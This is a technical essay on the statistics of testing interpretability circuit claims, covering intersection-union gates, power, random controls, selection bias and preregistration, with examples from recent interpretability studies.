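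## The statistics of requiring two tests to pass

A researcher who requires both tests needs to know how often the combined test will pass a false claim and how often it will reject a true one. The theory comes from quality control. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considers a buyer who wants upholstery fabric that is strong, colourfast and fire-resistant. The buyer tests each property separately at the same significance level, such as 5%, and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

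### Why the pair needs no correction

The null hypothesis is that the fabric fails at least one standard. For the joint gate, let $H_L$ be the hypothesis that the heads in $S$ don't affect the loss as claimed, and $H_S$ the hypothesis that they don't have the claimed structure. The circuit claim is false if either one is true, so the null hypothesis is their union:

$$H_0 = H_L \cup H_S$$

The gate passes only when the tests reject both $H_L$ and $H_S$, which makes it an intersection-union test. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, apply this kind of test to trials that check whether two versions of a drug behave alike in the body.

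The proof that the test works is short. Suppose the claim is false because the heads lack the structure. Then

$$P(\text{both tests pass}) \le P(\text{structural test passes}) \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the level of each test. The same argument applies if the loss effect is missing. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most $\alpha$, however the two tests are related. This is useful because the tests concern the same heads and may share the same random control sets. The researcher also doesn't need a joint statistical model of losses and attention scores.

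Both tests pass at level $\alpha$ exactly when the larger p-value is at most $\alpha$, so the joint p-value is

$$p_{\text{joint}} = \max(p_{\text{loss}},\, p_{\text{struct}})$$

If the running example gave $p_{\text{loss}} = 0.01$ and $p_{\text{struct}} = 0.20$, the joint p-value would be 0.20 and the gate would fail. Lowering $p_{\text{loss}}$ to one in a million would leave the joint p-value at 0.20.

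Pooling the p-values with Fisher's method for independent tests gives a very different answer. Their product is $q = 0.002$, and the combined p-value is $q(1 - \ln q) = 0.014$. Fisher's null hypothesis is that both criteria are false, so rejecting it supports only the conclusion that at least one criterion holds. The loss test had already given good evidence of that.

Researchers need to correct for multiple testing when they would accept any one of several successes. For example, if passing either of two independent tests at the 5% level were enough, a claim false on both counts would pass 9.75% of the time. The US drug regulator, the FDA, explains in its 2022 guidance for drug companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, that a trial needs no such correction when it must succeed on every endpoint, because there is only one way to succeed.

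The terms are easy to confuse. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger corrects blog readers who had credited him with the "union-intersection" method. That method combines tests differently and requires each test to use a level below $\alpha$ to keep the overall level at $\alpha$.

Xu's gate combines both kinds of rule. All three measures must move in the predicted direction, which needs no correction, but only one has to stand out from the controls, so a false claim has extra chances to pass that part.

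### Whether the gate is too strict

If both criteria are false and the tests are independent, two tests at the 5% level both pass only 0.25% of the time. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) object to the FDA's guidance on these grounds in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*. Two independent tests at 0.025 give a 0.000625 chance of a mistaken approval. They point out that testing each endpoint at $\sqrt{0.025}$, or about 0.158, would bring the chance back to 0.025 and give much more power.

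That calculation applies only when the drug has neither effect. If it has only one effect, but a strong one, it will nearly always pass the test for that effect, and the chance of a mistaken approval is about 0.158. The equivalent threshold for the joint gate would be $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.224, so the running example would pass with its structural p-value of 0.20. Niehaus and colleagues accept that each test should keep its own level if the aim is assurance about each effect. A circuit claim needs this assurance because it asserts both that the heads matter and how they work. The FDA also rejects much smaller increases in the level, such as from 0.05 to 0.06 or 0.07, to recover lost power.

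Berger shows that a false pass is most likely when one property just misses its standard and all the others are excellent. For circuits, this corresponds to heads that the model depends on heavily but that work differently than claimed. These heads pass the loss test almost every time, so only the structural test can prevent a false claim.

The structural test must therefore keep its 5% error rate even among very important heads. A comparison with random heads may not guarantee this, because important heads could have sharper attention than unimportant ones, whatever their function. More than 5% of important non-induction heads might then outscore the random sets. A researcher could check by comparing $S$ with other heads whose removal raises the loss about as much, if the model has enough of them.

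### The cost in power

Power is the probability that a true claim passes. If two independent tests each have 80% power, a true claim passes both with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, so requiring both rejects 36% of true claims. If the tests are dependent, their joint power can range from 60%, when they never reject the same true claim, to 80%, when they always reject the same ones.

To reach 80% jointly, two independent tests of equal power each need

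$$\sqrt{0.8} = 0.894$$

The FDA rounds this to 90%, which also keeps the joint power at or above 80% when the tests are dependent. If each test fails at most 10% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is at most 20%.

For a one-sided test of a mean at the 5% level, the sample needed to detect a given effect is proportional to $(1.645 + z)^2$, where $z$ is the normal quantile for the desired power. This is 0.842 for 80% power and 1.250 for 89.4%. The ratio of the two sample sizes is

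$$\frac{(1.645 + 1.250)^2}{(1.645 + 0.842)^2} = 1.36$$

A study that needed 100 independent observations for each test needs 136 for each when both tests must pass. The increase is smaller when one test is nearly certain to pass. If the loss test has 99% power, the structural test needs only 80.8% power.

Drawing more control sets does not strengthen the structural test the way a larger sample can. If 8% of all eligible sets have a prefix-matching score as high as that of $S$, the structural p-value settles near 0.08 however many sets the researcher draws. Measuring the scores on more text can help if noise hides a real difference between the heads.

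The chance of passing every test falls quickly as conditions are added. Suppose a gate requires each of five heads to show both prefix matching and copying, with a separate test for each property in each head. Ten independent tests with 80% power would all pass only 11% of the time. Each would need 97.8% power to give an 80% chance of passing them all. In practice the tests would probably be correlated, which would reduce the problem. A researcher can also avoid it by running a single test on the lowest score in the set.

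*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (Panossian, 2026) gives an extreme example from outside interpretability. It tested whether two language models build more similar programs from a theory when it is written as explicit instructions instead of prose. Support required 27 criteria to hold under two methods of analysis and for two hypotheses, or 108 evaluations. If these were independent, each would need 99.8% power for an 80% chance of passing them all. Failing such a strict requirement is weak evidence against a theory unless one also knows how badly it failed. The theory tested here failed 89 of the 108 evaluations, so it did not come close to passing.

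### How much a few controls can show

Suppose $S$ is no different from a random set. If a researcher ranks it with $n$ random control sets, it is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places, ignoring ties. It comes first with probability $1/(n+1)$, so that is the smallest p-value the ranking can give.

A 5% gate needs at least 19 controls, and with exactly 19, $S$ has to beat all of them. The table gives the chance of passing at 0.05 for a strong candidate, which 1% of eligible sets can match, and for a weaker one, which 10% can match.

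| Random controls | Smallest possible p-value | Strong candidate passes | Weaker candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 0% | 0% |
| 19 | 0.050 | 83% | 14% |
| 99 | 0.010 | 99.7% | 2.5% |
| 999 | 0.001 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

With 19 controls, one unlucky draw can make a very good candidate fail. Extra controls usually take little compute, since each requires only another run of a model that is already loaded.

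Xu's test of five layer-0 heads in OLMo 1B, on texts with a repeated pair, shows how much the number of controls can matter. The loss rose by 1.85 nats, against an average of 0.60 for the five random control sets (standard deviation 0.69), and Xu reports the candidate as 1.83 standard deviations above the controls. If the controls' true mean and standard deviation were known and their effects were normally distributed, the one-sided p-value would be 0.034.

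But Xu estimated both numbers from five values. To allow for this, we can treat the candidate as a possible sixth draw from the same distribution and compute

$$t = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}$$

where $x$ is the candidate's effect, and $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $n$ controls. With $n = 5$, this gives $t = 1.67$. The t distribution with four degrees of freedom then gives a p-value of 0.085. That assumes Xu divided the squared deviations by four when computing the standard deviation. If Xu divided by five, $t$ falls to 1.49 and the p-value rises to 0.105.

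The ranking needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. None of the five controls matched the candidate, so its p-value is 1/6.

| Analysis of the same result | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 1.83 standard deviations, read as a normal score | 0.034 |
| t-test, deviations divided by four | 0.085 |
| t-test, deviations divided by five | 0.105 |
| Rank among five controls | 0.167 |

Only the first analysis would pass at the 5% level. With five controls, a candidate needs to be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean to pass the t-test, well above Xu's threshold of 1.8. Xu also allows one control to match the candidate, which is lenient because a random set would do at least that well a third of the time.

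The five heads may still be important. Ablating all 16 heads in the layer raised the loss by 1.78 nats, slightly less than ablating the five alone, so these five seem to account for most of the layer's effect on this test. But the test used too few controls. The layer contains 4,368 possible sets of five heads, so using more of them would have allowed a much finer comparison.

Ablation effects may also be far from normally distributed. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tried to test whether ablation damages a language model's comprehension and text production together. The damage was heavy-tailed, with a few values much larger than the rest, so indices comparing the two kinds of damage mostly reflected whichever was larger. With a distribution like that, five controls could easily miss the extreme sets that determine how unusual a candidate is.

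### Searching many heads

The intersection-union argument covers a single candidate circuit, not a search through many circuits for one that passes. Suppose a researcher tests 40 groups of heads that all affect the loss but lack the claimed structure. If the structural tests are independent and each has a 5% error rate, at least one group will pass both tests 87% of the time.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each joint p-value by the number of groups tested. If 40 groups are tested, each needs an uncorrected p-value of at most 0.00125 to pass at 0.05, which takes at least 799 random controls. The number of controls needed grows with the number of groups.

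The correction for multiple testing depends on how many groups the researcher could have reported after seeing the test results. Xu divided the heads into 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 groups, 40 in all, but chose one candidate without looking at any ablation results. The loss test therefore needs no correction for the other 39. It would need one if Xu had ablated all 40 and reported the most damaging group.

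Another remedy is to search as widely among the controls as among the real candidates. If 144 heads had random scores drawn from a normal distribution, the highest would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. That score would look impressive compared with a single random head, but repeatedly drawing 144 random scores and recording the highest each time would show that it is ordinary.

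This remedy works poorly when scores have a maximum. Saldaña Ulloa dealt with heavy tails by replacing damage scores with ranks, but the highest scores in random data were then close to the maximum. Suppose we rank 144 heads on two unrelated tasks, scale each ranking from 0 to 1, and look for the head with the largest difference. In random data, that difference exceeds 0.97 about 5% of the time. A head that really differs between the tasks would therefore pass only if it ranked almost at the top for one and almost at the bottom for the other. The correction controls false passes, but the test has very little power.

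### Selecting on the score that decides the gate

Selection can make a criterion useless even without any noise. Suppose a researcher picks the five heads of GPT-2 small with the highest prefix-matching scores and then compares their average score with that of random sets. Leaving ties aside, the selected set has, by construction, the highest average of all 481,008,528 possible sets of five from the model's 144 heads. The researcher can therefore make the p-value as small as they like by drawing more random sets, even if the network is untrained.

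Testing on fresh text prevents the researcher from mistaking a lucky measurement for a real difference, but the selected heads will still score highly if differences between heads are stable. Huang compared GPT-2 small's five most damaging heads with random sets on fresh examples and got a p-value of 0.001. This is good evidence that the damage is reproducible, but any model in which some heads consistently matter more than others would probably give a similar result.

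When both tests must pass, this kind of selection leaves only one real test, the one for the criterion the researcher didn't select on. The result can still be informative, but the researcher shouldn't count the automatic pass as independent support.

The two tests can also overlap because they include the same quantity. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew an apparent link between comprehension and production after finding that both scores included the target token's log-probability, which explained most of their variation. Requiring both tests could have the same fault if the structural test measured how much each head raises the correct token's logit on the text used for the loss test. The 5% limit on false passes would still hold, but the structural test would add little to the loss test.

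A method can also pass a fixed accuracy threshold automatically when one answer is much more common than the others. For example, suppose a method for reading people's native languages from a model's activations must be 85% accurate. If 90% of the people in the test are native French speakers, a program that always answers "French" will pass. Adding a second threshold doesn't help if the same constant answer passes that one too. A test of the pronoun circuits discussed earlier would have the same defect if 90% of the correct answers were "he", because a circuit that ignored the names and always favoured "he" would look accurate.

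Running the simplest alternatives through both tests can reveal whether the combined requirement is too weak. Depending on the claim, useful alternatives include a constant answer and a randomised network. If either passes both tests, the thresholds are too low or the tests need more balanced examples. Multiplying the two tests' pass rates can give the wrong joint rate, because the tests may be correlated. If 30% of random sets of components pass each test, 9% pass both when the tests are independent, but as many as 30% do when the same sets pass each one.

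### What counts as one observation

A claim that certain heads matter in one particular model is about that model and a population of prompts, so independently chosen prompts can serve as replicates. A claim that training tends to produce such heads is about a population of training runs, so each trained model is one observation, even if it is tested on thousands of prompts.

Suppose a researcher measures an ablation effect in $R$ independently trained models, using $P$ fresh prompts for each. If the true effect varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma_r$ and between prompts with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, the standard error of the average is

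$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{RP}}$$

With hypothetical values of $\sigma_r = 0.3$ nats and $\sigma_p = 1$ nat, testing one model on 2,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.30 nats from the full formula but only 0.022 from the second term alone. Treating prompts as replicates of training would therefore understate the uncertainty by a factor of 13. Testing the same model on a million prompts would leave the standard error at 0.30, but testing five models on 2,000 prompts each would reduce it to 0.13. With a single model, the researcher can't estimate $\sigma_r$.

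Having few models also limits how small the p-value can be. Suppose the null hypothesis is that, in a new training run, the chosen heads are equally likely to do more or less damage than their controls. If they do more damage in all $R$ runs, the p-value is $1/2^R$. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.063 with four runs and 0.031 with five. For a joint claim, the structural score would also have to beat its controls in all five runs.

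Panossian made 320 calls to language models, but randomised the format of the theories in 16 blocks of 20 calls. One random bit per block decided which half received instructions and which received prose. Panossian therefore treats the blocks as the independent units and the calls within each block as repeated measurements. The analysis compares the result with all $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ ways the random bits could have fallen.

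The same reasoning applies to claims about architectures. Xu's 2,000 texts per test provide a good deal of evidence about these particular copies of OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, but two models are only two observations of dense transformers. Xu therefore limits the conclusions to the models and texts in the study.

### Why a p-value needs a minimum effect

A trivial effect can have a very small p-value if the controls hardly vary. In Xu's natural-text test of OLMo 1B, random ablations changed the loss by −0.121 nats on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.043. A set whose removal raised the loss by 0.001 nats would have been 2.8 standard deviations above that average. It would have met the loss threshold even though removing it lowered the probability of the right token by only about a tenth of a percent.

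A threshold in standard deviations also corresponds to different effect sizes in different tests. In the natural-text test, 1.8 standard deviations is a difference of 0.08 nats from the average control. In the test with repeated pairs, it is 1.24 nats, or 16 times as much. A gate that uses only this threshold therefore requires a large effect on repeated pairs but almost none on natural text.

The gate therefore needs a minimum effect, $\delta$, in meaningful units. The cleanest way to include it is to change the null hypothesis from "no effect" to "an effect of at most $\delta$". The FDA allows this where a drug must achieve at least some minimum benefit, as in some vaccine trials. For an estimated effect $\hat{\Delta}$ with a known standard error and a roughly normal distribution, the loss criterion passes at the 5% level if

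$$\hat{\Delta} - 1.645\,\text{SE} > \delta$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.10 nats and the standard error is 0.02. An estimate of 0.15 passes because the left-hand side is 0.117. An estimate of 0.12 fails because the left-hand side is 0.087, even though the estimate is six standard errors above zero.

A looser rule would require a significant difference from zero and an estimate above $\delta$. An estimate of 0.12 would pass, but so would about half of all estimates when the true effect is exactly $\delta$, so passing is weak evidence that the effect exceeds the minimum. The stricter rule has less power, and a true effect must be about 2.5 standard errors above $\delta$ to have an 80% chance of passing. Failing the stricter rule doesn't show that the effect is smaller than $\delta$, which would require an equivalence test.

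The structural criterion needs a minimum as well. Uniform attention gives a prefix-matching score of about 0.014 for 50 repeated tokens. If all the other heads in a layer scored close to that, a head with a score of 0.03 could outrank them while sending 97% of its attention elsewhere, and calling it an induction head would be odd. A fixed minimum score, such as 0.3, would reject it, though the exact figure is a judgement about how much of the head's behaviour the claim should describe.

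A loss threshold is often easier to justify as a fraction of the behaviour than as a fixed number of nats. In the running example, the researcher could measure how much lower the intact model's loss is on the second copy of a random sequence than on the first, and require that ablating $S$ remove at least 20% of that improvement. The same rule could then apply to models with different levels of skill.

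Whether a result passes can depend on whether the analysis uses the original numbers or their ranks. In Panossian's study, the instruction format brought the two models' programs closer together on one of the main measures, and the effect was nominally significant under both methods. With the original numbers, it also passed a strict threshold of 0.0025. With ranks, the p-value was 0.028, but the effect was about a tenth as large and fell below the minimum Panossian had set beforehand. The plan did not establish which method gave the right effect size, but it required the result to pass under both, so the criterion failed.

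## Fixing the criteria before the data are seen

The 5% limit on false passes holds for one fixed analysis, but the induction example could be analyzed in many ways. The researcher could replace the heads' outputs with zeros, means or values from other inputs. They could measure loss, logit difference or accuracy, judge structure by the average head or the weakest one, and draw control heads from the same layers or from the whole model. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 defensible versions of the joint gate. If the researcher tries several and reports one that passes, the chance of passing a false claim rises above 5%, and readers can't tell by how much.

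Researchers can change their criteria after seeing the data without being dishonest. Someone who gets a disappointing result from zero ablation can find good reasons to prefer mean ablation, but probably wouldn't have looked for them if the circuit had passed. Preregistration makes the researcher choose the ablation method before seeing the results.

### How far the choices can move a conclusion

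*Explanation Multiplicity*, a single-author preprint by Ajay Mahale, measures how much such choices matter for GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. The question arose from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document each system's general logic. A circuit is an obvious candidate for that document, but the document is of little use if a second competent analyst, using the same software on the same model, would write something incompatible.

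Mahale took every option from published software: 7 search methods, 4 metrics for judging a circuit, 3 thresholds, 2 prompt variants, 5 random samples of prompts and 22 ways to ablate. (Two ablation methods need no corrupted prompts and the other five can each use four kinds, so 2 + 5 × 4 = 22.) Together they make

$$7 \times 22 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 18{,}480$$

analyses. Before the main run, Mahale registered the list, the decision rules and a program that turns any circuit into a short statement. The statement names the layers that dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each direction the result could take.

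Fewer than half of the registered analyses produced a statement. One search method crashed every time, which removed 2,640 analyses and left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of those (52.3%), which left 7,561.

Let $N$ be the number of analyses that gave a statement and $n_c$ the number that gave statement $c$. The flip rate is the chance that two analyses picked at random disagree:

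$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The chance that two statements drawn at random would differ was 73.2%, against a registered threshold of 20%. If there had been nine equally common statements, the chance would have been 88.9%. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the total, attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in early layers. The second most common, with 28.5%, attributed it to a sparse circuit in late layers.

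| Held constant | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Search method | 70.2% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Number of edges in the circuit | 27.5% |

Of the choices an analyst makes in advance, the metric matters most, but analysts who agreed on it would still disagree more often than not. The number of edges has a larger effect, but in this design it is a result of the analysis, not an advance choice. Disagreement also varies widely around the 27.5% figure. All circuits with 5,000 edges or more led to the same statement, while 45% of pairs of 10-edge circuits led to different ones. With size held constant, random edge sets led to different statements 42.3% of the time, so the searches did find something.

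The overall figure is harder to interpret because the threshold discarded analyses unevenly across metrics. Only 13 of 3,960 analyses failed when the metric was comprehensiveness, which scores the damage from removing a circuit, compared with 3,083 of 3,960 when it was sufficiency. Comprehensiveness therefore accounted for 52% of the surviving statements instead of the planned 25%.

Registration would have stopped an analyst from seeing both "early" and "late" and then picking one, but two analysts who registered different plans could still have disagreed. A registered gate covers the result of only one analysis, so a researcher who wants to claim more should register several versions and report how many pass. Mahale proposes a similar rule, which allows a statement to be filed only if a large enough share of the analyses produce it. Even the loosest version of the rule required 80%, and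 the most common statement came from 41.1% of the analyses.

The study covers one model and one task, and its claims are about where a circuit is and how big it is. Claims about mechanism, such as "these heads copy names", might be more or less stable.

### A registration for the induction example

A registration of the joint gate has to fix everything the researcher could otherwise adjust after seeing a result. The table gives an example for a newly trained model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small. Published studies already report which heads in GPT-2 small itself have high induction scores, so registering a prediction about those heads would be pointless, even with fresh random sequences. Layer numbers start at 0.

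| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Components | The three heads in layers 5 to 11 whose separate ablation raises the loss most on 500 selection sequences |
| Intervention | Ablate all three together, replacing each output with the same head's output at the same position in a random sequence that has no repeat |
| Outcome | Mean cross-entropy loss on the second copy of 50 random tokens, except the copy's first token, over 1,000 fresh sequences |
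| Structural measure | Each head's prefix-matching score in the intact model, and its boost to the correct token's logit relative to other tokens in the sequence, on 200 further sequences |
| Null distributions | 999 random sets with the same number of heads from the same layers, used for both criteria |
| Seeds | 1 for the selection sequences, 2 for the loss test, 3 for the structural test and 4 for the random sets; one trained model |
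| Loss threshold | $p_{\text{loss}} \le 0.05$, and 95% confidence that ablation removes more than 20% of the improvement from the first copy to the second |
| Structural threshold | $p_{\text{struct}} \le 0.05$ for the lowest prefix-matching score in the set, and every head scores at least 0.3 and boosts the correct token |
| Exclusions | No verdict if the intact model's loss falls by less than 1 nat from the first copy to the second, or if a software check finds the code replacing anything besides the three outputs |

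The limit to later layers is meant to exclude previous-token heads. Because the selection rule uses ablation effects, the selected heads will probably meet $p_{\text{loss}} \le 0.05$ whatever their function. The claim is most likely to fail on the 20% minimum or the structural threshold. There are enough control sets even if all three heads share a layer, because a layer's 12 heads give 220 possible sets of three.

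The registration must also say what each outcome allows the researcher to claim.

| Loss criterion | Structural criterion | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | These are induction heads, and this model relies on them to continue repeated random sequences. |
| Pass | Fail | This model relies on these heads to continue repeated random sequences. |
| Fail | Pass | These heads attend and copy as induction heads do, but the test did not show that the model relies on them. |
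| Fail | Fail | The test supported neither part of the claim. |
| No verdict | No verdict | The experiment could not test the claim. |

The file should also state when reruns are allowed. A reasonable rule would let the researcher repeat a crashed run with the same seeds, but not add sequences, heads or control sets after seeing a p-value.

### A ledger of 42 predictions

Some interpretability researchers have registered detailed plans, but none of the three designs described here requires any single claim to pass both a loss test and a structural test. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied a rule that small language models learn and then lose. After "Sue cried because", for example, a model with 11.5 million parameters learned to prefer "she" to "he". When trained on web text, the model followed the rule on 94% of test items by step 925 but on almost none by step 3,500,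 although the training data still contained evidence for the rule.

They registered 42 predictions. For seven groups of predictions, they also named a "hard falsifier", a result that would count against the idea behind the whole group.

| Subject of the predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable | Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0 | 1 | 0 | None set |
| Which rules survive training | 4 | 0 | 0 | Not triggered |
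| Public models | 2 | 2 | 0 | None set |
| How common a rule must be to survive | 0 | 2 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Margin between "she" and "he" | 3 | 1 | 2 | Triggered |
| Adding evidence to restore the rule | 3 | 3 | 2 | Triggered |
| Removing evidence to destroy it | 3 | 0 | 2 | Not triggered |
| Timing of the added evidence | 1 | 1 | 2 | Not triggered |
| A second rule ("a" or "an") | 3 | 2 | 0 | None set |
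| New kinds of test sentence | 3 | 0 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 | 2 of 7 |

A prediction could not be scored if it failed either of two validity gates. The instrument gate required the margin, the difference in log-probability between the two pronouns, to reach at least 0.5 nats at some point in training. The intervention gate voided any edit to the training data that also damaged unrelated skills. In one condition, the rule disappeared in all three runs as predicted, but the edit damaged two other skills in two of those runs. Li and Sreedhar therefore voided a result that would otherwise have counted as a pass.

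An "unscoreable" category could easily be used to hide failures. Here the conditions for it were fixed beforehand and the ledger includes all eight cases, so a reader can allow for them. The category also affects the falsifiers. The timing falsifier could be triggered only if the margin was valid in at least two of the three early-dose runs. It was valid in one, so "not triggered" means very little in that row.

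The registration had small gaps. One prediction was that unrelated skills would stay "within noise", but the registration didn't define noise, and the researchers chose ±0.05 only when they scored the prediction. The late choice made no difference because the averages all lay between 0.98 and 1.00, but a result near the limit would have been hard to judge.

The design doesn't pair a loss measure with a structural one, because accuracy and the margin both come from the model's output probabilities. The researchers also examined individual heads and found that one in the last layer accounted for 75% to 90% of the margin in models that kept the rule, but they label that work exploratory and attach no verdict to it.

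### Conclusions written before the results

Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, also registered the wording of the conclusions. (This is not Xu, whose ablation studies appear in earlier sections.) Xun studied a model with 25.7 million parameters that answers questions about cause and effect. When a correlation and the causal effect have opposite signs, the model's answers match the correlation, even though a simple classifier can read the causal structure from its activations. Xun tested whether one could find that information and get the model to use it.

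| Gate | Required | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the effect was measurable | At least 25 of 50 | 11 | Fail |
| Similarity of internal features across types of evidence | At least 0.7 | 0.061 to 0.068 | Fail |
| Share of behaviour restored by transplanting activations | At least 0.5 | 0.889 | Pass |
| Remaining bias towards the correlation, with a detector deciding when to intervene | At most 0.08 | 0.382 | Fail |
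| Remaining bias, intervening every time | At most 0.08 | 0.264 | Fail |

The conclusion for each possible failure was written in advance. When the fourth gate failed, the registered conclusion was that the information had been located, but this method had not made it affect the model's behaviour. The method failed because the detector never fired on the 2,400 outputs that needed correcting, so the intervention never ran on them. The registered conclusion was right, but Xun's first explanation, that the intervention disturbed the model without helping, was wrong. Xun corrected it after checking the individual records.

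Xun then registered an amendment that removed the detector, which led to the fifth result. The amendment's rules also prohibited a planned follow-up experiment after that result. Without this rule, it would have been tempting to run the follow-up and report whichever part looked best.

The pre-written conclusion for the fifth gate was that corrections of this type are "bounded as a whole" at this site. The evidence is too weak for that claim, because Xun tried only two strengths. The bias fell from 0.382 to 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength, which isn't clearly a plateau. Writing a conclusion before seeing the data prevents researchers from changing it to fit the results, but someone still has to check that the planned experiment could support it.

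This design includes both behavioural gates and a structural comparison, but Xun used them in sequence. Failing the similarity gate changed the next stage of the project but did not block the later claim about location. Similarity between features is also weak evidence about mechanism, so the design falls short of a joint gate, which would require passing both a loss test and a structural test before claiming a circuit.

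### A control group that wasn't blank

Another paper by Xun, *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled*, adds a library of "slots" to a transformer. Training with type labels encourages the model to send each type of evidence to its own slots. Xun tests this by measuring how much a slot's identity reveals about the type of evidence, then comparing the result with shuffled labels to get a z-score. Under the registration, the measure would be interpretable only if the control models, trained without type labels, scored between −2 and 2.

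At 125 million parameters, the three models trained with labels scored between 5.6 and 7.8, which would normally be convincing. But one of the two controls scored 2.38, so Xun suspended the claim. An untrained model scored −0.23 and five tests with shuffled labels stayed within the limits, so the measurement seemed sound. A second copy of the control then scored 3.89. The control had evidently developed some organisation without labels, so zero was the wrong baseline.

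Xun replaced the baseline with a direct comparison, in which every labelled model had to beat every control by at least 3 standard deviations. Five of the six comparisons passed, but the sixth reached 2.68, so the gate still failed. The rules allowed one larger replication, with new models and 1,280 questions instead of 320. It met all nine of its criteria.

Xun devised the new comparison after the original gate had failed, so some suspicion is reasonable. Fixing the comparison's thresholds before training new models limits the problem, but the choice of control still mattered. One labelled model scored only 2.21 against an additional control that the rules excluded from the verdict.

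Of the three designs, this one comes closest to requiring both tests, because it registers separate criteria for structure, the effect of interventions and loss. But the loss criterion only requires that adding the library raise the loss by less than 0.02 nats, which doesn't test whether the model relies on the library. The intervention criterion requires that edits to the slots leave the answers almost unchanged, and they did, changing them by at most 0.0000034. The slots are clearly organised by type, but a claim that their contents produce the answers would fail if both tests were required.

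### Objections to registering

Researchers can't register a test of a circuit they haven't thought of yet, and much of interpretability consists of looking around inside a model until something turns up. This is a good reason to leave exploration unregistered, provided that the researcher labels it as exploration and tests the resulting idea on new data. Exploration and registered testing can alternate. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of failures in merged models, keeps seven versions of its plan. The sixth was written after the first main result, but it left that verdict unchanged and set rules only for later experiments. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) registered two sets of follow-up analyses and appended the outcomes without editing the rules. A positional cue that had contaminated the scoring data appeared again in a further GPT-2 sample but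 not in Gemma, another language model.

A harder objection is that most of these registrations are files in the researchers' own repositories. Researchers often record a hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if the file does. A matching hash shows that the file is the one they recorded, but it doesn't prove when they recorded it unless someone else holds a copy. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) states that its hashes and timestamps are local records and not a third-party registry. Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, acknowledges that dates in a repository are only as reliable as its history, which its owner can rewrite, and suggests signed entries or an outside timestamping service for adversarial settings.

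Even a public registry can't show that the researcher hadn't already run the experiment. This is a bigger worry for small models than for medical trials, because the experiments take so little time and compute. The localisation and release experiments in *Located but Not Releasable* took 4.22 GPU-hours in total, and Lu's first two pilots were run and judged within about 15 minutes. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), one run started 18 seconds after the rules entered the repository, and its output recorded which version of the rules it used. This is good evidence that the run followed those rules, but it doesn't rule out an unreported trial run the day before. Registering the test before anyone has trained the model would give much stronger protection.

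Private registration also lets a researcher register many studies and publish only those that pass. Lu addresses this by keeping every attempt in a catalogue, where 17 of the 18 completed studies were negative. Registered reports go further, since reviewers judge the protocol before any results exist. A 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, tried this format.

Thresholds can also be arbitrary. In Xun's smaller slot models, the average structural score was 0.0998, and the registered minimum for "strong" evidence was 0.10, so Xun recorded the result as "moderate". The difference of 0.0002 has no scientific meaning, but the threshold has to be set somewhere, and a researcher who sets it after seeing the data will usually choose one that their own near misses pass. McCann credits three of the bracket-tracking project's most useful results to clear failures against fixed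 thresholds. The exact threshold matters less when the result is far from it. Mahale's threshold was a flip rate of 20%, and the measured rate stayed between 70% and 77% under nine other ways of sorting circuits by size.

A mistake in the registered measurement itself is more serious. Lu's study tested whether ideas from solid-state physics could help compress language models, with an autonomous AI agent running the experiments. One registered check required a correlation of at least 0.40 and passed with 0.523. Lu later discovered that, on average, 84% of the positions in some of the attention data were padding (filler tokens with no content). With the padding excluded, the correlation was 0.047. Registration did not prevent the error, but having the original rule on record made the reversal easy to see.

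A registered safeguard may also never run. Lu's project had a hook, a small program meant to stop a paper from being built or published unless a registration file predated the results. Four months after the first registrations, Lu found that none of the project's three settings files activated the hook, and there was no evidence that any of them ever had. Activating it would have achieved little, because when Lu tested the part that looks for numerical claims, it found none in the whole manuscript and misread "50K tokens" as a temperature. The registrations still had their dates, which Lu describes as a record rather than a means of blocking publication.

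Xun's detector also failed silently. In both cases, logging each run of the check would have exposed the problem, as would a test case that a working check was certain to reject.

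## What can be claimed when the structural test fails

When a set of components passes the loss test but fails the structural test, the researcher can still claim something, but less than the mechanism's name suggests. The table below extends the example registration's verdicts to any circuit claim and adds cases where only one criterion can't be scored, for instance because the intact model can't do the task.

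| Loss criterion | Structural criterion | Strongest permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The behaviour depends on these components, and they have the structure that the named mechanism predicts. |
| Pass | Fail | The behaviour depends on these components. Their mechanism is not established. |
| Pass | Unscoreable | The behaviour depends on these components. Their mechanism is untested. |
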